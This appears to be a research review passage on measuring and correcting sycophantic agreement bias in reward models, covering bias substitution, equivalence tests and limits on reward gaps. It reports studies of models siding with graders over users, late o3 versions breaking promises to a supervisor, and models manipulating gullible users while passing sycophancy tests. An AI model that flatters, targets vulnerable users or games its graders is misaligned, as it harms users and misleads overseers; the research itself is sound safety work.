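| Hiding the conclusion or softening the wording | Bias triggered by clues that remain in the text | Ask evaluators to guess the conclusion, and compare human ratings of each version seen alone |
| Averaging opposing camps | Half the difference between the two camps' biases, plus any bias they share | Compare pooled labels for equally sound memos on each side, separately for each subject and each group of users |
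| Deducting points for recorded priors | 30% of the effect if the record has a reliability of 0.7 | Check the corrected ratings against a second, independent measure of priors |
| Debate | Mistaken initial views that survive the arguments | Report accuracy separately for evaluators who began right and those who began wrong |
| Penalising answers graded as sycophantic | Agreement that the grader misses | Score the same text after the user praises it and after the user criticises it |
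| Linear edit of a reward model | Agreement with wrong suggestions, along with a loss of helpful agreement | Suggest right and wrong answers, both on questions the model can answer and on ones it cannot |
| Retraining on artificial pairs | A penalty on agreement even when it is justified | Include pairs in which the agreeing answer is the better one |
| Giving less weight to flagged comparisons | Any bias that the judge model fails to recognise | Report the judge's accuracy and the improvement separately for each type of bias |

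## Does the correction still hold after a model is trained on the signal?

Training changes which answers a model gives, so a fixed audit set may no longer represent them. Suppose 1% of an adviser's draft memos contain subtle flattery that the corrected reward model scores above everything else. An audit set of 50 drafts has a 61% chance of containing none of these memos, so the correction may well pass. If developers then use best-of-N with 64 drafts, about 47% of the batches will contain at least one flattering memo, and the reward model will choose one in each of those batches.

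A larger audit set would catch that flaw, but it would not solve a second problem. When developers stop rewarding one feature of an answer, training may push the model towards a correlated one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, analyse when this happens and why audits miss it.

### Corrections aimed at one feature

Lamparth and colleagues begin with a list of measurable features, such as length, stated confidence and agreement with the user. They approximate the reward on the audit set as a weighted sum,

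r ≈ g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + … ,

where φ is the amount of a feature in an answer and g is how much the reward rises with that feature when the others stay the same. A correction aimed at one feature is any change to the reward that brings that feature's g closer to zero on the audit set. The simplest version subtracts the feature's whole contribution:

corrected r = r − g₁φ₁.

If developers then check the same feature on the same audit set, they will always find a g of zero, because they calculated the correction to produce that result. The weights may be different for the answers a model gives after training.

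To classify the outcome, developers compare a model trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether the true quality of the answers changed, and whether there was a change in any other feature that does not itself make an answer better.

| Quality of answers | Other irrelevant features unchanged | Another irrelevant feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Success with a side effect |
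| Same | No effect | Substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection here includes any loss of quality without a change in another irrelevant feature, not just a penalty on correct advice that agrees with prior beliefs.

The outcome can also depend on which audit set developers use to estimate g. In one calculated example, the reward rose with the targeted feature at some levels and fell at others. Changing only the feature's average level in the audit set changed the outcome from a success with a side effect to a harmful substitution.

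### Why audit scores cannot separate the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the audit set can reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the auditors know the true quality of every answer in that set. Their proof is an example in which one correction has four different outcomes.

The abstract features in the proof could be agreement, confidence and quality. Suppose the reward is the sum of all three, although only quality matters. The correction removes agreement, which leaves confidence plus quality. The three features are uncorrelated in the audit set. All four cases use the same audit set, reward and correction, so every audit score is the same across them.

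The cases differ only in the starting model, the one that developers are about to train. Training on the original reward pushes agreement up, and any feature correlated with agreement in the starting model's answers moves with it. The correction removes that push. If the features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the optimisation pressure β is also 1, the correction has these effects:

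change in confidence = −(correlation between agreement and confidence)

change in quality = −(correlation between agreement and quality).

| Agreement–confidence correlation | Agreement–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
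| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The original proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between the two irrelevant features in the middle rows, so the second feature falls instead of rising. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction as substitution, which is broader than the usual meaning. The case in the last row is a realistic worry for advice, because if users are often right, an adviser's more agreeable answers may also be better.

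The proof shows that audit scores can mislead, but not that they usually do. In a study that Lamparth and colleagues review, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. Accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-N selection worked and 0.61 with how well reinforcement learning worked. An audit is therefore informative, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to substantially different results.

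The proof also requires the audit set to differ from the starting model's answers. If developers instead draw the audit set from that model and know the optimisation pressure, they can estimate the result of training by giving more weight to high-reward answers. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers the starting model rarely gives, like the 1% of flattering memos.

An audit based only on rankings also can't detect a change in the scale of the rewards. If a correction halves every reward, each answer keeps its rank, but the optimisation pressure is halved. The trained adviser might then agree with users less only because training changed it less. Developers can check for this by comparing the spread of rewards on the same answers before and after the correction.

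A second proof shows that developers can identify the outcome if they measure true quality and every irrelevant feature in both trained models. This follows almost directly from how the outcomes are defined, which uses the same measurements. In practice, developers have to choose which features to measure, so they can conclude only that none of those replaced the original.

The proof compares only averages, so developers should also measure each feature separately for congenial and uncongenial advice. An adviser might become more confident when it agrees with the user and less confident when it disagrees.

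### An experiment with a length penalty

The main experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* concerns length, not agreement. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using a reward model from the Skywork series. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (word fragments) and trained four models at each setting. They then asked the models factual questions from the TriviaQA test and had them state how likely each answer was to be right.

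| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Share of correct answers abandoned when the user objected | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

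The larger penalty shortened answers as intended, and the multiple-choice test showed no sign of harm. But the models became more confident while getting many more open-ended questions wrong. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy close to their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. With the smaller penalty, confidence also rose and accuracy also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance.

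Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, and hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty further discourages hedging. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since they did not test whether the reward for confidence drove the change. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the penalty may have harmed accuracy in some other way.

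The size of the harm is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the larger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Each model answered 1,000 questions, which would normally give a much narrower interval, so the four training runs must have differed considerably. The experiment used only one starting model, one reward model and one set of training requests.

Another model might have changed differently. When Miao and colleagues trained models with a similar length penalty, the remaining problem they identified was that the models were too cautious and refused requests. They did not compare these refusals with those of a model trained without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused them.

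Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published length corrections by having five reward models each choose the best of 64 answers. One of these corrections, by Huang and colleagues, had looked successful on pooled data. An AI judge, with an allowance for length, compared the answers chosen after the correction with those chosen before it. The corrected choices won between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time. They were significantly worse for two reward models and significantly better for two. On school mathematics, the accuracy of the answers chosen by AllenAI's reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

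The other correction was Fein and colleagues' linear edit, this time aimed at length. It improved the choices of four reward models, which won 51.5% to 54.4% of the time, but the choices of AllenAI's model won only 46.2% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure other irrelevant features in this test, so the losses could reflect either substitution or overcorrection.

### Thirty published corrections

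None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed has enough evidence to show that a correction succeeded without side effects. In five of them, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the best-of-64 retest. Another twelve reported better answers after training or selection but did not measure enough other features to rule out side effects. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on answer quality. Some of these corrections may have worked well, but nobody has reported the measurements needed to tell.

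One correction in the survey was designed specifically for sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used a reward model's internal state to estimate how sycophantic an answer was, then subtracted that estimate from the reward. They used the corrected reward to choose the best of up to 32 pieces of feedback on poems. With one reward model, choosing from more pieces made the selected feedback more sycophantic without the correction and less sycophantic with it. With another, sycophancy fell even without the correction and fell further with it.

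The correction kept working as the optimisation pressure increased, which is encouraging. But Papadatos and Freedman did not measure the quality of the chosen feedback or any feature other than sycophancy, so another unwanted feature may have replaced it.

### What could replace open agreement?

The claim that an agreement penalty will lead to substitution is still a prediction, but researchers have measured one of its preconditions, that agreement is correlated with other features. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that an AI judge classified as endorsing the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter than other replies (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0), after adjustment for the model and the post.

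If the same correlation holds in an adviser's answers, penalising endorsement could make them longer. This is uncertain, because when the models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, siding with the person had no reliable association with the length of the models' replies. Research by Beigi and colleagues suggests the opposite effect. When they trained a model to exploit a reward model's preference for either long or sycophantic answers, its answers became both longer and more sycophantic.

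For policy advice, subtler forms of agreement may matter more than length. The following example is an illustration, and no experiment has tested it. An official who favours a higher minimum wage asks for a memo, and the corrected reward model penalises memos that openly endorse the official's view. The adviser therefore makes no recommendation, but it could still please the official in several ways:

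- It opens by praising the official's unusually good grasp of the evidence.
- It describes three studies that found higher incomes in detail, and mentions the one that found job losses in half a sentence.
- It offers a choice between no increase, 5% and 25%, so that the 5% the official already wanted looks like a sensible compromise.

A grader that checks only whether the recommendation matches the official's view would not penalise any of these memos, even though reading them might leave the official more convinced of that view.

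Developers could look for this without guessing which form it will take. They would send the adviser the same request many times, stating at random that the person asking supports or opposes a higher wage. They would then remove any direct reference to that opinion from the memos and ask readers to guess whether each memo was for a supporter or an opponent. If readers were right clearly more than half the time, the stated opinion would still be affecting the advice.

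Some of that effect could be legitimate, because a good adviser may address an opponent's particular doubts. Developers should therefore also compare how much of the relevant evidence each memo includes and what readers with no prior view believe after reading it.

### Does the model side with its grader?

An adviser might also give balanced advice in a test only because it expects the grader to reward balance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this tendency, which it calls reward-seeking. A grader can be a reward model during training, a scoring system in a test, or a monitor watching the model in use.

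The researchers could have told a model in its instructions what the grader wanted, but models are often suspicious of such statements and may recognise them as a test. Instead they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a particular coding style while users prefer the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. They then calculated

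grader gap = how often the model uses the style when graders favour it and users oppose it − how often it does so when users favour it and graders oppose it.

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents must describe these preferences as conflicting. If they mentioned only the grader's preference, a model might adopt the style because it inferred that users wanted it too.

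Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more strongly against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The models' preferences changed much less when two of those three conflicted with each other.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the grader's preference conflicted with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking that promise.

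| Version of o3 | Promises broken when it believed graders reward finishing the task | Promises broken when it believed graders reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. If tested only when it believed that graders reward honesty, the late version would have looked far more honest than the early one.

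To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. But on three other sets of coding tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which started out favouring graders, but the test may also overstate how far some models side with graders. The test did detect a large change in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. That model's average grader gap on one style rose from 33 to 86 points.

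Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may seek reward in some settings and not in others. They suggest that the method could measure other tendencies. To test an adviser, the documents for one copy could state that graders reward agreement while users want candid criticism, and the documents for a second copy could state the reverse. If the first copy agreed with users much more often than the second, the adviser's candour would depend on what it thought graders wanted. Good audit results would then be weak evidence of how it would behave when it expected a different grader.

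### A short protocol

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with best-of-N or a short training run on at least two starting models from different families. Developers should run the test once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, keeping the requests and the amount of training the same. The requests should include questions with known answers in which the user states an opinion that is right in some questions and wrong in others. Developers then take four measurements on the starting models and on the models that result from each reward.

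| Measurement | How to take it | Warning sign after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of answers that endorse the user's opinion, separately for right and wrong opinions | Agreement with right opinions falls, or agreement with wrong ones does not |
| Confidence | Stated probability of being right, compared with the share of answers that are right | Confidence rises without a matching rise in accuracy |
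| Length | Average number of words, separately for congenial and uncongenial advice | One kind of advice becomes longer or shorter than the other |
| Accuracy | Share of known-answer items answered correctly, marked without using the reward model | Accuracy falls |

Best-of-N takes less compute than brief training, but it can only select from answers that the starting model already gives. Brief training can also reveal behaviour that the model learns during training. Developers should repeat each training run several times, because the four runs under the larger length penalty differed widely, and should set an equivalence margin for each measurement in advance. If the two starting models give different results, developers should not assume that the correction will work on a third.

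If accuracy falls, Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating the test with weaker versions of the correction. If a half-strength agreement penalty produces better answers than no penalty, the full penalty was too strong. If no strength improves on the original reward, agreement probably carried useful information, and weakening the penalty will not solve the problem.

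## How much residual agreement effect can a training signal tolerate?

The harder developers train on a signal, the less residual agreement effect it can tolerate. Suppose a reward model scores agreeing answers 0.4 points higher, as it would if raters chose them 60% of the time. Suppose also that an adviser initially agrees with 20% of the false beliefs people bring to it. According to the theory of Shapira and colleagues, moderate training would raise that share to 27%, and ten times the optimisation pressure would raise it to 93%.

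### From a reward gap to a change in behaviour

The theory covers requests in which the user states or implies a false belief. Agreement with a true belief is warranted, so it does not count here. Four quantities matter for each request:

- p, the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the belief
- r, the reward an answer receives
- Δ, the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting answers
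- β, the optimisation pressure.

Ideal training, which strikes the best balance between reward and drift, multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Agreement therefore rises exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(βr) among the starting model's answers. If the pressure is weak, the correlation with the reward itself decides the direction, and the rise is approximately

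β × p(1 − p) × Δ.

The term p(1 − p) is largest when the model agrees half the time. With β = 1, a gap of 0.4 raises agreement from 50% to 60%, but it raises 1% agreement to only 1.5%. If a model almost always gives the right answer whatever the user believes, training has little agreement to amplify.

Many other papers use β for the inverse quantity, the weight on the penalty for drift, so a large β in those papers means weak pressure. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, gave the drift penalty a weight of 0.01, which corresponds to β = 100 here. Values of β are comparable only when the rewards are on the same scale. Training that stops early applies less pressure than its β implies. Developers can estimate the actual pressure after training by measuring how steeply the change in each answer's log probability rises with its reward.

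### Setting a limit

Suppose a developer decides that wrongful agreement, meaning agreement with a false belief, may rise from 20% to no more than 22%. The calculation is simplest if agreement adds the same amount, Δ, to the reward of any answer. Then

odds after training = odds before training × e^(βΔ).

The odds of wrongful agreement are 0.25 at a rate of 20% and 0.282 at 22%. To keep the rate from rising from 20% to more than 22%, e^(βΔ) can be at most 1.128, so βΔ must stay below about 0.12. At β = 1, the reward gap Δ can be as large as 0.12, which corresponds to raters choosing agreeing answers 53% of the time. At β = 10, the gap can be only 0.012, which corresponds to 50.3% of the time.

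This limit applies to the whole reward gap, which also includes any reward that correcting answers receive for being true. If truth adds 0.5 points and agreement adds 0.4, Δ is −0.1, and with β = 1 wrongful agreement falls to about 18%, compared with 13% without the residual effect. The strict limit of 0.12 on the residual effect therefore applies where raters cannot tell a false answer from a true one, as with the more persuasive misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' tests.

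If the rewards vary in other ways, the average gap can mispredict whether wrongful agreement will rise or fall. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.5, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% are flattering enough to score 5. Agreeing answers then score 0.45 points less on average than correcting ones. With β = 0.5, wrongful agreement falls from 20% to 18%, but with β = 1 it rises to 27%, and with β = 2 it rises to 95%. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which rare high scores for correcting answers have the opposite effect. Developers should therefore compare the average of e^(βr) for the two kinds of answer, using the β they intend to train with.

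Best-of-N selection has no β and depends only on how the answers rank. If scores within each kind of answer follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.12 raises wrongful agreement from 20% to about 25% when N is 64. If the answers would otherwise tie, as the official's two memos did, any positive gap decides the choice every time.

### Testing whether the effect is small enough

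A non-significant test result is not enough for a correction to pass. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. No test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but researchers can rule out effects large enough to matter.

Developers first fix an equivalence margin, the largest residual effect they will treat as negligible. For the 22% limit at β = 1, the margin is 3 percentage points on either side of an even split. The developers then ask evaluators to choose between equally sound answers, one congenial and one uncongenial, and run two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a true preference of 53% or more for the congenial answer, and the other whether they rule out 47% or less. The correction passes if both tests succeed at the 5% level,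 or equivalently if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 47% and 53%.

If the congenial answer wins 51% of 2,400 comparisons, the interval runs from 49.3% to 52.7% and the correction passes. If it wins exactly half of 400 comparisons, the interval runs from 45.9% to 54.1%, so the correction fails despite showing no sign of bias. A result of 51.5% in 10,000 comparisons is significantly different from 50% but still passes because the effect is small. Developers who care only about excess agreement could drop the test against 47%, but they would then no longer be testing for overcorrection.

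Lakens gives a sample-size formula for comparing two groups. Halving it for a single set of choices gives

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / margin².

The first number allows a 5% chance of error in each test. The second gives the correction a 90% chance of passing each test, and therefore an 80% chance of passing both, if there is no residual effect. The 0.25 is the variance of a choice between two equally popular answers.

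| Optimisation pressure β | Largest reward gap | Largest preference for agreeing answers | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 53% | about 2,400 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 50.3% | about 240,000 |
| 100 | 0.0012 | 50.03% | about 24 million |

Some published formulas require fewer comparisons. The one in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) requires only about 1,700 in the first row because it gives each test an 80% chance of success, which leaves about a 60% chance of passing both. According to the same paper, the requirement grows without bound as the true difference approaches the margin. If evaluators' true preference for congenial answers is 1.5 points, a developer needs about 6,900 comparisons to show that the effect is below 3 points.

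Repeated ratings from one person provide less information than the same number of ratings from different people. Suppose the preference for congenial answers has a standard deviation of 16 points across evaluators, and each evaluator makes 20 comparisons. Each comparison then provides about a third as much information as an independent one, so the test at β = 1 needs around 7,000 comparisons from 350 people.

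Developers must choose the margin before they see the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margin its data would have satisfied, but notes that this only rules out larger effects and does not establish equivalence. It also warns that a limit on one round does not limit the effect that accumulates over many rounds. If a developer trained an adviser five times in succession and each round used the full allowance of 0.12, wrongful agreement would rise from 20% to 31%.

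A margin borrowed from another field may be much too wide. *TextSeal* (2026) used a 5% margin to test whether people preferred text with or without a hidden watermark. With the same margin here, raters could choose agreeing answers 55% of the time, and training would then raise wrongful agreement from 20% to 23% at β = 1 and to 65% at β = 10.

Testing the reward model's scores can take far less data than testing people's choices, because scores show the size of a preference as well as its direction. If the score differences between matched answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, developers need about 15,000 pairs to test the limit at β = 10, compared with 240,000 human comparisons. But the answers in each pair must be almost perfectly matched in quality, since a real difference worth 0.012 points would use up the whole margin.

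Developers should test the reward model even if the ratings pass. Shapira and colleagues show that when the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, the reward gap equals the average log odds with which raters choose agreeing answers over correcting ones. When the fit is imperfect, the gap can differ from that average. If all the choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by one percentage point on average, the difference could be as much as 0.11, which is nearly the whole allowance at β = 1.

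### How large is the gap in practice?

Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps on general-knowledge questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with three publicly available reward models. On about 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers received the higher average reward.

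Some of that may reflect style. The instructions for agreeing answers asked the model to support the user, so those answers may have sounded more encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. The reward models were also small, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, so the percentage may differ for the ones leading developers use.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts how behaviour changes. They split the questions into those where agreement earned more and those where correction did, and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N increased, wrongful agreement rose in the first group and fell in the second. This supports the theory's prediction about the direction of the change but does not test its size, so the limit of 0.12 still depends on assuming ideal training.

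In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI model grade answers from three real preference datasets for inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing an incorrect claim. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' choices, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

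| Dataset | Only the preferred answer agreed wrongly | Only the rejected answer agreed wrongly | Share of these pairs in which wrongful agreement won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | 55% |
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | 58% |
| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 50% |

At face value, the first two datasets exceed the 53% limit for β = 1 and the third satisfies it. None of them is large enough to show that the preference is below the 50.3% limit for β = 10. Even Community Alignment has only about 4,300 such pairs, which is enough to estimate the share to within about 1.3 points at best.

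These shares measure bias only roughly. The researchers did not match the answers for quality, so a wrongly agreeing answer may have won because it was clearer or more complete. Three AI graders also agreed only moderately about which answers were inappropriate, and random grading mistakes would push the shares towards 50%.

The difference between the datasets seems to fit a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, who suggest that ratings are more biased when people rate answers to their own requests. If a request contains a misconception, a rater who shares it is likely to prefer the answer that repeats it, and the person who wrote the request is especially likely to share it. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own requests. However, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) explains that Community Alignment's annotators rated answers to prepared requests first and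 then to requests they had written. Community Alignment also differs from the other datasets in its subjects and its raters' nationalities.

The conjecture therefore remains untested. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning the same pairs of answers to the person who wrote the request or to somebody else. They would need about 10,000 independent comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference in preference for agreement. The result would matter for commercial chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that Meta trained one of three reward models on whether users of its chatbot reacted to an answer with "Love", so every rater judged an answer to their own request.

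### When a small average hides a large effect

An average gap close to zero can result from large gaps in opposite directions. Suppose agreement scores 0.6 points higher than correction on 35% of requests and 0.4 points lower on the rest, for an average gap of −0.05. With β = 1, wrongful agreement rises from 20% to 31% on the first group and falls to 14% on the second, so the overall share barely changes. With β = 10, it rises to 99% on the first group and falls almost to zero on the second, which brings the overall share to 35% even though correction scores higher on average.

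The agreement effect varies between real datasets. When Chatbot Arena users made incorrect claims about moral or personal matters, they preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, users who made such claims preferred the less agreeable answer 2.3 points more often.

Bias can be just as uneven across people. Suppose 2% of users choose agreeing answers 90% of the time and everyone else has no preference. The average preference is 50.8%, well within the margin for β = 1. But if a model can recognise the 2%, training at β = 1 raises its wrongful agreement with them from 20% to 69%. The average over all users is still 21%, so the model also meets the developer's 22% limit.

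Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that models can learn this kind of targeting. They trained a small language model on approval from simulated users, some of whom were considering harmful behaviour such as drug use. A minority approved when the model encouraged them, and their background information included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy tests did not change.

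Safety data did little to prevent the targeting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training examples, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. In a separate travel-booking setting, the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

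Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit, since a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer. Zhang and colleagues tested what a model learns when it can't identify the susceptible users, and found a smaller effect that reached everyone. They trained a model to give emotional support to simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these validation-seekers from 0 to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. For every 10-point increase in the share, the model endorsed 3 to 4 percentage points more of the posters whom other Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Training without validation-seekers produced no increase.

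The trained models could still distinguish people who were at fault from people who were not, but they had become more likely to endorse both. Asking for honesty made little difference. Endorsement rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who wanted to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who made no request. When the researchers told the model each user's goal during training, it learned to endorse at least 96% of posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became less likely to endorse other at-fault posters.

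Their results suggest a limit that does not depend on β. If the relationship is linear, validation-seekers can make up only about 5 or 6% of the users in training if agreement is to rise by no more than 2 points, compared with 24.6% by default in the training environment they used. This estimate applies only to their model and amount of training, and both this experiment and the one by Williams and colleagues used simulated users. In a partial replication with a second model, agreement also rose in one run without validation-seekers, so the mix of users may not explain all of the effect there.

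Commercial assistants often have the information that targeting requires. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph user profile before asking a question. A profile that matched the user increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The study tested models that were already trained, but it shows that such information affects when they agree.

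Developers therefore need to apply the margin separately to every group that a model could recognise. A random sample would need 120,000 comparisons to include 2,400 from a group that makes up 2% of users, so deliberately recruiting from small groups is much cheaper. Testing many groups also makes it more likely that a sound correction fails at least one test by chance. For a sound correction to have an 80% chance of passing in all of 20 groups, a developer needs about 4,900 comparisons per group.

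Some susceptible people will not belong to any group that developers think to test. Developers can find them by asking each evaluator to judge 20 matched pairs. An evaluator with no preference has only a 0.6% chance of choosing the congenial answer at least 16 times, whereas one who chooses it 90% of the time has a 96% chance. If 20 of 1,000 evaluators are this strongly biased and the rest have no preference, developers who flag everyone with 16 or more congenial choices would catch about 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 6 others.

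### Removing the gap with a penalty

Developers can also subtract the gap from the reward instead of deciding how much of it to tolerate. In Shapira and colleagues' agreement penalty, the deduction is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative,

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model does, the one trained with this penalty is the closest to the model that uncorrected training would have produced.

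If agreement always adds the same amount to the reward, λ equals Δ. In the example with rare flattering answers, however, λ is zero at β = 0.5, 0.4 at β = 1 and 2.2 at β = 2, so developers have to recalculate it whenever they change β. The penalty also leaves wrongful agreement at its original level, 20% in the example, even if better ratings would have reduced it.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty. To apply it, developers must know which beliefs are false and detect every answer that agrees with them. Suppose the detector misses a fifth of the agreeing answers and the reward gap is 0.4. Training at β = 1 raises wrongful agreement only from 20% to 22%, but β = 10 raises it to about 75%, because training favours the answers that the detector missed. Zhang and colleagues tried their own penalties but do not recommend them as a fix, because the results differed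 so much between training runs.

### How strict should the limit be?

A rule that allows no residual effect is easiest to justify when pressure is high or when a model can identify susceptible users, because a tiny average effect can then do great harm to a few people. But no finite test can show that the effect is zero, so every signal would fail the rule, and developers trying to satisfy it might overcorrect. A more workable rule is that training must not increase wrongful agreement, which Shapira and colleagues' penalty is designed to ensure. Developers would still need to allow a margin for measurement error.

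Developers can test whether a model stays within a limit on drift, such as the rise from 20% to 22%. The theory does not justify allowing 2 points, and the right number is probably smaller for medical advice than for film recommendations. The limit also measures drift from the starting model, so an adviser that already endorses 40% of false beliefs would pass if training left it at 40%. Developers therefore also need a ceiling on the final level.

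Another view is that a signal is good enough if it is better than the best available alternative. A signal that rewards truth by 0.5 points and agreement by 0.4 is biased, but with β = 1 it reduces wrongful agreement from 20% to 18%. An unbiased signal that does not reward truth would leave it at 20%, so choosing it over the biased one would make the adviser worse.

The obvious alternative to human ratings is an AI judge with written criteria, which Shapira and colleagues suggest could avoid inheriting raters' biases. But AI judges can also introduce an agreement effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and with other judges whose criteria emphasised the opposite. The rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% after training with the first group of judges and 36.9% after training with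 the second. In log odds, the difference is about 0.12, as large as the whole rise from 20% to 22%. The researchers deliberately selected values likely to encourage agreement, and randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions, so the result doesn't show how AI judges usually affect agreement.

Comparing signals isn't enough, because the best one available may still be bad. A developer should first set a ceiling on wrongful agreement for each recognisable group, then choose the most useful signal that stays below it. Any other feature that replaces agreement during training has to count against a signal too. If no signal stays below the ceiling, the developer can reduce the training pressure, β, since the limit applies to the product of β and Δ. A signal with a 55% preference for agreeing answers would stay within the 22% limit at β = 0.6, although the adviser would also learn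 less from everything else in the ratings.
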